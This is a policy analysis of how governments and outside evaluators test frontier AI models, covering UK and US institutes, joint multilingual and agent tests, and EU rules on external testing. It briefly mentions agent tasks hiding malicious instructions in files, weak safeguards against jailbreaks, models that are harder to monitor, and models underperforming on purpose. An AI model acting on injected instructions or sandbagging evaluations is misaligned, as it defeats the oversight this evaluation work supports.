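The announced subjects were a poor fit for dangerous capabilities, though, because mathematics, reasoning and coding are measures of general ability. Tests in these subjects could serve as a first tier that takes few resources, but people with the relevant expertise would still have to do the in-depth tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

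Letting developers decide whether to share results also makes the results less useful to a government. If ten developers take a test and the three with worrying results keep them private, the institute sees seven good results and might conclude that the field is safer than it is. Finally, Scale's main business is supplying training data to AI companies, so it would be testing models made by its own customers or their competitors. A government could reduce these problems by requiring developers to share every result and by repeating a sample of the tests itself. It would then need some staff of its own, though fewer than if it ran all the tests.

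### What governments can do that private testers cannot

Working out in detail how an attack might happen often requires sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them, which government testers can get. The UK institute employs people from the intelligence agencies and works with those agencies on emerging threats. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. If testers know which step a hostile group currently fails at, they can spend their time testing whether a model helps with that step. Tests based on sensitive information are harder for outsiders to check, and the UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

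Governments also have some influence with developers. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later. Companies have a practical reason to cooperate, because the institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested and helps developers fix them.

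In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic did not provide the institute with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

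The companies restored access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An interruption that short does little harm unless a major release falls within it, but this one showed that the institute depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute put more effort into work that does not require early access, such as helping private British testers and maintaining Inspect, its free evaluation software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use.

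Government status also does not guarantee the deepest access. The UK institute's website mentions privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Five months later, METR had staff inside Anthropic with access close to that of the company's own employees.

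### What neither institute can do

Neither institute can compel a company to provide a model or stop it from releasing one. Britain would need legislation to give its institute these powers. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

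The US government has more power over models than its testing institute does. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. No public rule connects such restrictions to test results.

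The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would create such a connection. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information on their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The bill went to two House committees and had not become law by the start of December.

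The bill has an exception that would let a developer release a model if the government failed to finish its review on time. This protects companies from endless delay, but a reviewer with too few staff would often miss the deadline and be unable to hold back a dangerous model. Congress would therefore also have to fund enough testers to finish reviews on time.

### Why test models that are behind the frontier?

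Open-weight models lag slightly behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months when it released its V4 model in April 2026, according to Transformer. METR's 2025 results suggested about six months.

A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, because the level of skill needed to make a virus or break into a hospital's network doesn't rise when a better model comes out. Once a leading closed model reaches that level, open-weight models will probably reach it some months later. OpenAI could repair GPT-5.5's safeguards, watch for suspicious requests and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that people run on their own computers, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals.

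The UK institute's original rules would overlook a dangerous open-weight model that lagged behind the frontier. Under those rules, the institute favoured systems likely to match or beat the best, and it began standard-tier testing when light tests suggested an advance on the previous best model. A model six months behind the frontier would never qualify, even if it were the first that anyone could download and use to carry out a serious cyberattack. For open-weight models, testers need a trigger based on a fixed level of danger.

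Testing the leading closed models also gives early warning of what later open-weight models could do. If DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag applied to cyber skills, open-weight models would have matched GPT-5.5 between July and October 2026. The true date could fall outside that range, because the estimate is for general performance and the lag for a single skill may differ. Even so, a government could use such an estimate to decide how soon hospitals and water companies must fix known weaknesses.

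The main objection is that testing an open-weight model after release comes too late. Nobody can withdraw it, and the closed models have already shown that the capability exists. The force of this objection depends on when the testing happens, as the earlier calculation about dividing effort between models can show. If the harm that testers could avert differs between two models, the first should get more sensitivity than the second by

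ln(pv / qw) / g

Here p and q are the chances that each model is the dangerous one, v and w are the harm averted by finding out that it is, and g is the distance past the threshold. Suppose a closed model is four times as likely as an open-weight one to be dangerous, g is 1, and the tester has a total sensitivity of 2 to divide between them.

| Harm averted by a finding on the open-weight model, compared with the closed one | Sensitivity for the closed model | Sensitivity for the open-weight model |
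|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| Half as much | 2.00 | 0 |

Before release, a finding on an open-weight model could well be worth four times as much, because the developer can still decide not to publish the weights, which nobody can take back once they are out. After release, it may be worth less than half as much, since it can only help people defend themselves. Deep tests on open-weight models are therefore best done before release, but testers then need the developer's consent, as they do with closed models.

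Light tests after release are still worth running because they cost little. METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen suggests they cost a few thousand dollars per model, which an institute with £66 million a year could afford for every important open-weight release. The institute would also have the kind of access it asks companies for, since it could remove the model's refusals and train it further to find out what the model can really do. No company or foreign government could interrupt that access.

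## Sharing tests between countries

Every government can download an important open-weight model on the day of its release, so ten national institutes could easily spend the same week running much the same tests on it. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) warned of such duplication and proposed a single body to divide the work. Governments have since formed a looser network of institutes, which has published three joint tests.

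### The consortium proposed in 2023

In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed only six organisations outside the AI companies that tested for large-scale risks. They thought all except RAND had strong ties to the companies. Nothing prevented these evaluators from concentrating on the same subject. Half of them might study deception while none studied a model's ability to plan far ahead. Evaluators rewarded for quick progress would favour risks that are easy to measure. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability or a flaw in a method could inform the others only through personal contacts and academic papers.

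They also expected competition to lower standards. If a law requires an accredited evaluator's approval before release but lets the developer choose the evaluator, a lenient evaluator wins customers by offering the same approval with less trouble. Countries can undercut each other's standards in the same way, because a lenient country attracts companies while the rest of the world shares the risk.

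The consortium would act as a go-between for companies, evaluators and governments. It would also set standards, advise regulators and certify evaluators. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly alert other evaluators and developers, who might agree to pause work on similar models.

A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model, and the consortium would classify the model, mainly by how much computing its training would require. Evaluators would search the largest models for unexpected abilities throughout training. Models on the scale of an earlier generation would face equally strict tests, but evaluators would already know what to look for, so commercial firms or even software could do much of the work. The most skilled people could then concentrate on the newest models. Like the UK institute's early rule, this classification could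 miss a dangerous model trained with little computing, although the consortium could also consider other factors.

The consortium would assign each of the largest models to several evaluators, chosen for their strengths. It would certify evaluators to test for particular dangers and fix the price of each kind of evaluation, so that enough evaluators specialised in each danger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognised that fixed prices might need an exemption from American antitrust law.

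They left open how to fund the consortium itself. Evaluators could pay it dues from the fees they charged developers, or governments could subsidise it, though they might then threaten to cut the money. Another model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Larger contributors have occasionally sought more influence, mostly without success.

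### The network that governments built

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. (Many use the abbreviation AISI, for AI safety institute or, in Britain, AI Security Institute.) Developers and private evaluators, who would have belonged to the consortium, are not members. The network's joint exercises have covered how to test models, and each member still decides which models to test.

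In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

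It has been slower to test models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercise published after July 2025. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they grew sixteenfold between then and November 2026.

### Testing in many languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in November 2024, which tested one model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept, meant to begin working out how countries could test together.

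Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second joint test, in February 2025, to find out whether results depend on the test's language, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards in five categories of harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest. The participants also had an AI model grade the answers, and its grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

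The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of nine members, all but the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but carried a hidden risk, such as a malicious instruction in a file or a password in a tweet the agent was about to post. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and handled the harmless ones safely.

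Depending on the language, the larger agent, a closed model, passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, and the smaller, an open-weight model, passed 14 to 35 percent. No language was consistently safest. The larger agent passed 57 percent in English and 47 percent in Farsi, while the smaller passed 24 percent in English and 35 percent in French. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone can produce a gap of about ten points between two languages, so these differences are weak evidence that the language affected the results.

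Translation made the comparison even harder. If translators changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the task used, the tool could fail. Agents working in Farsi often finished only part of a harmful task that they completed in English. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, concluded that this reflected lower ability rather than safer behaviour, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

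Two AI graders assessed the same runs as the human annotators. One disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient. In one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. On average the two agents' pass rates differed by 23 points, so a grader's errors could be as large as the difference the testers wanted to measure. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

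### Changing the settings of a cyber test

The other part of the third exercise measured hacking ability. The British institute, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level tasks. The testers normally gave each model ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

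| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The test set, from Intercode to Cybench | Success fell from about 68% to 10% for model E, and from 57% to 8% for model F |
| Added instructions on how to reason | Success on Intercode fell by 1 to 6 points, with no significant effect in the overall analysis |
| Twice the limit on tokens | Almost no gain |
| One programming tool removed | A slight fall overall, because the agents usually found a way around the loss |
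| Temperature (the randomness of the model's output) raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%, while model F changed little |

The choice of tasks therefore mattered far more than most of the settings did. This is reassuring for countries that want to compare results from the same test set, but much less so for those that use different ones.

The finding on token limits may not apply to stronger models. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this, and the UK institute's later warning about tests with low token limits also suggests it. Both models in the study failed most of the Cybench tasks, however many tokens they used.

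Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 percent of model E's failures and 40 percent of model F's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the agents could not access from their environment, and both models failed it every time.

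The report on the exercise also contains a mistake. Its detailed results show that a higher temperature hurt model E's performance, but its key findings list model F instead. The statistics support the detailed results, so an institute that relied on the key findings would adjust the wrong model.

### Which countries can run the tests

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. They distinguished between contributing to a test and controlling the computing, model access and scoring it depends on. The table shows the main documented roles in the July 2025 exercise.

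| Member | Main contribution | Documented as running models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work on fraud and leaks | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Led the cyber work | Yes |
| European Commission | Cyber tests | Yes |
| Australia | Cyber tests, checks on the English grading | Yes |
| France | French translation and grading, a different prompt for the AI grader | Yes |
| South Korea | Korean translation and grading, tests of temperature and model size | Yes |
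| Japan | Japanese translation and grading, checks on the English grading | No |
| Canada | Farsi translation and analysis, help with the cyber analysis | No |
| Kenya | New fraud tasks, Kiswahili translation and grading, help with the cyber analysis | No |

Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. Either country may have chosen its role, or the reports may have left out some of its work.

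Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring system. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable, and the Kenyan staff who could best notice this had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but they found no public record of computing dedicated to its evaluations.

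They also studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa, all of which ran on temporary resources such as research grants and free credits from technology companies. They cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. But computing power isn't always the main obstacle. For one study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who analysed them on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals had no part in designing the study or analysing the results.

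Evaluators are also limited by their access to models. None of the five African projects that measured general AI performance documented access to a model before its release or to the internals of a proprietary model, so their evidence came too late to affect a release decision. Adan and colleagues left out legal protection for evaluators from their framework but cite earlier research in which people who probed models risked losing access or facing legal threats. That risk is probably greater for a university team than for a government institute.

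Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would cost more than sending all the work to Singapore or London, but it would give the network more institutes that could check one another's results.

### What sharing could save

Participants in the third exercise translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Each institute graded between one and three languages, whereas an institute working alone would have had to find people to grade all nine.

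The savings could be much larger for very long tasks. By the earlier rough estimates, timing people once on each of 20 such tasks would cost about $1.7 million, and running one model on them six times could cost up to $1.2 million. The table applies those figures to nine institutes that all want results for the same five models.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Errors that another institute could catch |
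|---|---|---|
| Every institute builds and runs its own tests | $69.3 million | Errors in the tasks and in the runs |
| One institute builds and runs the tests for everyone | $7.7 million | Few |
| One builds the tests and two run them separately | $13.7 million | Errors in the runs |
| Two build and run their own tests | $15.4 million | Errors in the tasks and in the runs |

These figures leave out the cost of designing the tasks and coordinating the work. Even so, two fully separate tests cost less than a quarter as much as nine, so countries can afford a second opinion and still keep most of what they would save by running only one.

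### What stands in the way

Some tests are too sensitive to share widely. A detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, could itself help an attacker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested both private and public channels for evaluators, because security and openness conflict.

Agreements with companies are another obstacle, because an institute that gets early access to a model may not be allowed to share the model or all of its findings. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because the terms are generally secret. The cyber exercise avoided the problem by using open models, but an institute still can't repeat the tests from the published report alone, because the report identifies the models only by letters.

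Institutes also have to agree on what they are measuring. In 2023, evaluators had no shared definitions or standards for reporting results. The second and third exercises made some progress on this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) calls for clearer guidelines for human graders and more thorough checks on the instructions given to AI graders. Common methods make results easier to compare, but a mistake in them can affect every country that adopts them.

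### Specialise or repeat the test?

Countries have good reasons to specialise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that what counts as useful help to an attacker depends on local infrastructure, institutions and criminals. Some of Kenya's fraud tasks involved M-Pesa, the country's mobile payment service, which the Hindi translators had to replace with an Indian service. Few testers in London or Singapore would know how fraud on these services works in practice. Rare scientific skills and intelligence on attackers may also be concentrated in a few countries.

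A second institute can either test a model for a dangerous capability that nobody has tested for or repeat the first institute's test. Suppose any test misses a dangerous capability 30 percent of the time, and the misses are independent. If the model has the untested capability, the second institute has a 70 percent chance of detecting it. Repeating the first test helps only when the first institute missed a capability, so it raises the chance of detection by 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. Repeating the test is therefore better only if the first capability matters more than about 3.3 times as much as the untested one, counting both how likely the model is to have it and how much harm detecting it could avert.

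In general, repeating a test for the first danger is worthwhile only if that danger matters more than 1/m times as much as the second, where m is the chance of a miss. This threshold is 1.7 if tests miss 60 percent of the time and 10 if they miss 10 percent of the time, so poor tests strengthen the case for repetition. But if the second institute uses the same faulty tasks as the first, it will repeat many of the first's misses. If it catches only half as many of them as it would with independent tests, the threshold in the first example doubles from 3.3 to 6.7.

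This favours testing for every serious danger once before testing for any twice, unless one danger is much more serious than the others or its tests are very poor. A network with six institutes that can run models could cover biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and autonomy and still have two institutes left to repeat the most important tests. At least one of those repeats would need to use separately built tasks.

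Repeating tests in more than one country also protects against losing a tester. If the British institute had been the only one testing models for cyberattack capabilities when the White House interrupted its access to new models in September 2026, every other member would have lost those results too. A backup institute would need its own access agreements, preferably ones that the same government could not block.

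Countries can sometimes repeat a test without adding runs, by splitting the runs between them. In the cyber exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Two institutes could therefore make five attempts each per task, in environments they had set up separately, instead of one institute making all ten. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the institutes would know to look for a fault before either government relied on the score.

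## European rules on which models need outside testing

The British and American institutes choose which models to test from those that companies offer them or that anyone can download, whereas the European Union sets rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers when a developer has to test a model and when someone outside the company has to.

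### Which models and which dangers

These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a large-scale risk to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter said they expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

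A fixed computing threshold is easy to check, and a model above it stays covered after a better one comes out. Under the UK institute's early approach, a model six months behind the frontier would no longer have been considered for testing. But the European rules do not cover specialised models, such as those trained on genetic sequences, because these are not general-purpose. A capable model trained with less computing than the threshold can also fall outside the rules, unless the Commission designates it individually.

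Companies that sign the Code must assess every covered model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, partly through open-ended tests. Few outside evaluators could cover the whole list, so a company would usually need several.

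### When a company has to test

During development, companies run light, often automated tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a decision to give more people access. A worrying result should lead to broader or deeper testing.

A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the European market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the skill of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. If a company keeps a model for its own use, the full assessment is never due, although the lighter tests still apply. The rules therefore only partly address Hobbhahn's concern about harm during training and internal use.

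After release, the company has to reassess a model if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons include further training, new tools, a serious incident and better testing methods. If the company changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the reassessment before releasing the change. It also has to update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model has not changed or a better one is due within a month. The UK institute wanted to test whenever the risk might have risen. The Code requires companies to do much of this, and makes them responsible for noticing when the risk has risen.

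### When outsiders have to test

Qualified independent evaluators must also assess the model before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company can skip outside testing if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that definition.

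Under the Code, evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most tests, along with adequate staff, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, a fifth of that time.

Companies must still admit outsiders after release, providing "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are again exempt. A company may not train its models on these tests without the evaluator's permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

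### A flagship and a smaller version of it

Suppose a developer trains a flagship model that scores higher than anything it has released before. The developer has no comparable model to point to, so outsiders have to test the flagship for all four dangers. Three months later the developer finishes a smaller, cheaper model, trained partly on the flagship's answers, that also counts as posing systemic risk.

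The flagship can now serve as a "safe reference model", because the developer knows it thoroughly, has completed a full assessment, has judged the risks acceptable and has sent its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The developer then checks three conditions for each danger separately:

- It foresees no materially different way for the smaller model to cause harm.
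- The smaller model scores no higher on light benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error".
- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The scores below are invented.

| Danger | Flagship's score | Smaller model's score | Other relevant differences | Outside tests before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 62 | 51 | None | No |
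| Cyberattacks | 70 | 58 | None | No |
| Loss of control | 48 | 44 | It writes out less of its reasoning, so it is harder to monitor | Yes |
| Manipulation | 40 | 46 | None | Yes |

The exception halves the outside testing in this case, but the developer still has to assess all four dangers itself. If it planned to publish the smaller model's weights, it could hardly claim the exception for weapons and cyberattacks, because users could remove the safeguards, which they could not do with the flagship. The Code lists the way a company releases a model as a source of risk.

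### How safe is "similarly safe"?

The exception could save a lot of work. Suppose each of the 5 to 15 companies releases one flagship and four smaller models a year, and testing a model for one danger takes three people 20 business days. Testing every model for all four dangers would then take 27 to 82 people working full-time, while testing only the flagships would take 5 to 16. A weaker copy of a tested model is also less likely than a new flagship to be the first to cross a danger threshold, so evaluators could skip the models where they would probably find the least.

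Whether it also exempts risky models depends partly on the benchmarks. Those on which both models score close to 100 percent are useless for the comparison, and small ones can miss real differences. Suppose a company uses four benchmarks of 200 questions each and ignores any difference within two standard errors, which is a margin of about ten points if the models answer around 60 percent of questions correctly. A new model that is really five points better on every benchmark would pass all four comparisons about half the time. With 2,000 questions per benchmark, the margin falls to about three points and the same model would almost never pass. The AI Office could reasonably require companies to give their margin in points and explain it.

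Low cost can also make a weaker model more dangerous. Suppose the flagship succeeds in 30 percent of attempts to break into a network and the smaller model in 10 percent, but the smaller model costs a tenth as much to run. An attacker can then make ten attempts with the smaller model for the price of one with the flagship. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. The Code lists scalability among the sources of risk, so a careful company would take this into account, but it would not learn this from the benchmark scores.

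A bigger weakness is that the reference model need not have had outside testing. A company can use as its reference a model it put on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, if it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, which METR tested only briefly, is old enough to qualify. The weakness matters less each year, because few new flagship models will score as low as o3.

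Gradual drift in ability could continue for longer, because the Code lets companies disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Once a company has fully assessed a similarly safe model itself, that model can become the reference for the next one. After five steps of two points each, the last model would be ten points above the only one that outsiders had tested. Companies have to add a safety margin for uncertainty, and if a reference model loses its status, they have a limited time to deal with the models that relied on it. A simpler protection would be to require outside testing of the reference model itself, which would require no extra testing for a company that had its flagship tested properly.

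### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta and the major Chinese developers had not signed by early 2026. Non-signatories must still comply with the Act if they offer their models in Europe. But the duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the Code, so a developer like DeepSeek could argue that its own tests are enough. Some of the most important open-weight models may therefore go without outside testing.

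Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Until then, the Commission cannot use these powers on the older models that companies may use as references.

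These powers go well beyond those of the British institute. But the European rules guarantee less time before release than the American AI Security Act, a bill that would give a government agency 30 days with a model before it is released. In Europe, a company can wait until the day of release to send its report to the AI Office. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and the office can normally check that decision only once the model is in use.

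The reports should nevertheless help the AI Office decide where to look. Each must describe the time and resources that evaluators had, include at least five random samples of the model's answers from every relevant evaluation, and justify any exemption from outside testing. The office has some testing experience, since it ran models in the international cyber exercise of July 2025. That exercise was much simpler than a full assessment of an unreleased flagship model.

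Checking exemptions would be a good use of a small testing staff. Suppose companies exempt 40 models in a year and two of the exemptions are wrong. If the AI Office tested ten of the 40 at random, and its tests were reliable, it would have a 44 percent chance of finding at least one of the wrong exemptions. It could do better by choosing the models with the weakest justifications. The possibility of a check would also give every company a reason to justify its exemptions properly.

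### What "appropriate" access should mean

A company can give an evaluator 20 business days but too little access to run a useful test. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which it defines as whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues turned these terms into three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time.

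| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, the option to switch off filters | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects words, the probabilities it gives to possible words | The ability to read and change its internal states, and to train it towards a goal the evaluator defines |
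| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Settings used in deployment, detailed test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
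| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large advances in ability | Even larger advances, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and AL2 clearly feasible for companies. For a new flagship model, the Code is probably better read as requiring AL2. According to its preamble, companies will often have to use methods that are at least state-of-the-art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

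The paper is inconsistent about whether evaluators at AL1 have enough time to repeat tests or design new ones. Its text describes them as having too little, but its table gives them 20 business days, the same as evaluators at AL2, and elsewhere the paper treats 20 business days as long enough for both tasks.

### Fewer misses and fewer false alarms

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access to a model reduces both kinds of error. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning can often tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. Training the model further may bring out an ability that prompts did not. Examining its internal states could reveal that it is underperforming on purpose.

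Access to a model's probabilities helps because some dangerous answers are rare. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers, because a model can succeed at a long task in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities.

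Evaluators with more time and information should raise fewer false alarms because they can repeat a surprising result and check the test for mistakes. Using the probabilities also reduces random variation in scores, so they are less likely to mistake a lucky run for a real ability.

The argument is plausible, but Charnock and colleagues support it with earlier research and did not measure either error rate. Much of the evidence for the deepest access comes from open models, because as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed one. Deeper access could also cause a new kind of false alarm. If an evaluator trains a model on virology problems and it then solves similar ones, the training may have taught it the skill. Evaluators can limit this by giving the model no more training than a likely attacker could, which fits the Code's rule on elicitation.

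### The security risks

Evaluators with more access can also do more damage, deliberately or by accident. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for several kinds of harm. They describe the ratings as indicative. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The table shows some of the high ratings with safeguards from the paper.

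| What the evaluator can do | Main risks rated high | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Finding ways around the model's safeguards | Time-limited testing, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Read internal parameters and states | Theft of the model, accidental leaks | Secure hardware, a ban on exporting data, logs of each session |
| Change the model, including by further training | Tampering, removal of safeguards, misuse, access that outlasts the evaluation | Isolated training environments, vetting, passwords that expire automatically |
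| See training data | Copying the developer's methods, accidental leaks | Approval for each need, access limited to the task |

Hurel and colleagues think that letting evaluators change the model is the riskiest kind of access overall. Charnock and colleagues include further training in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The two views differ less than they seem to if evaluators work on an isolated copy that the developer can delete afterwards, because their changes then can't affect the product. A copy without safeguards is still dangerous if somebody steals it, so the developer should keep it on its own servers.

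The RUSI paper describes how Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the complete model soon leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Evaluators can do most of the work at AL2 through a controlled connection without holding the weights, so they could not leak them in the same way. Their passwords could still be stolen, as METR's key was, and Hurel and colleagues recommend strong controls on passwords at every level of access.

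The two papers define the labels AL1 to AL3 differently. Charnock and colleagues include the model's raw reasoning and standing instructions in AL1, while the RUSI paper puts both in AL2. A developer could therefore promise "AL1 access" under the RUSI definition and give evaluators less than Charnock and colleagues believe the Code requires. Until the labels have one meaning, contracts and reports should list what the evaluator gets.

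The risk of a leak depends on the number of evaluators as well as their level of access. If each evaluator with deep access had a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 3 percent with three evaluators and 18 percent with 20. It therefore makes sense to give deep access to a few well-protected evaluators and ordinary access to many. The Code allows this for testing after release, because companies may set different numbers of evaluators, selection criteria and security measures for different versions of a model.

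### When a company cannot find an evaluator

Strict security requirements also reduce the number of evaluators who qualify. Secure hardware and staff vetting cost a small nonprofit proportionally more than a large one, and a company that demands them at short notice may find no suitable evaluator. Under the Code, the company could then release a flagship model without outside testing, even though the shortage of evaluators doesn't make the model safer.

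The earlier estimate suggests that there are enough evaluators over a whole year, because testing only the flagships would occupy at most about 16 of them full-time. But releases are not evenly spaced. If five companies launched flagships in the same month, testing them would require 60 evaluators at once, including 15 for weapons. A shortage is most likely in the fields with the fewest specialists, such as biology, where a missed danger could be among the worst.

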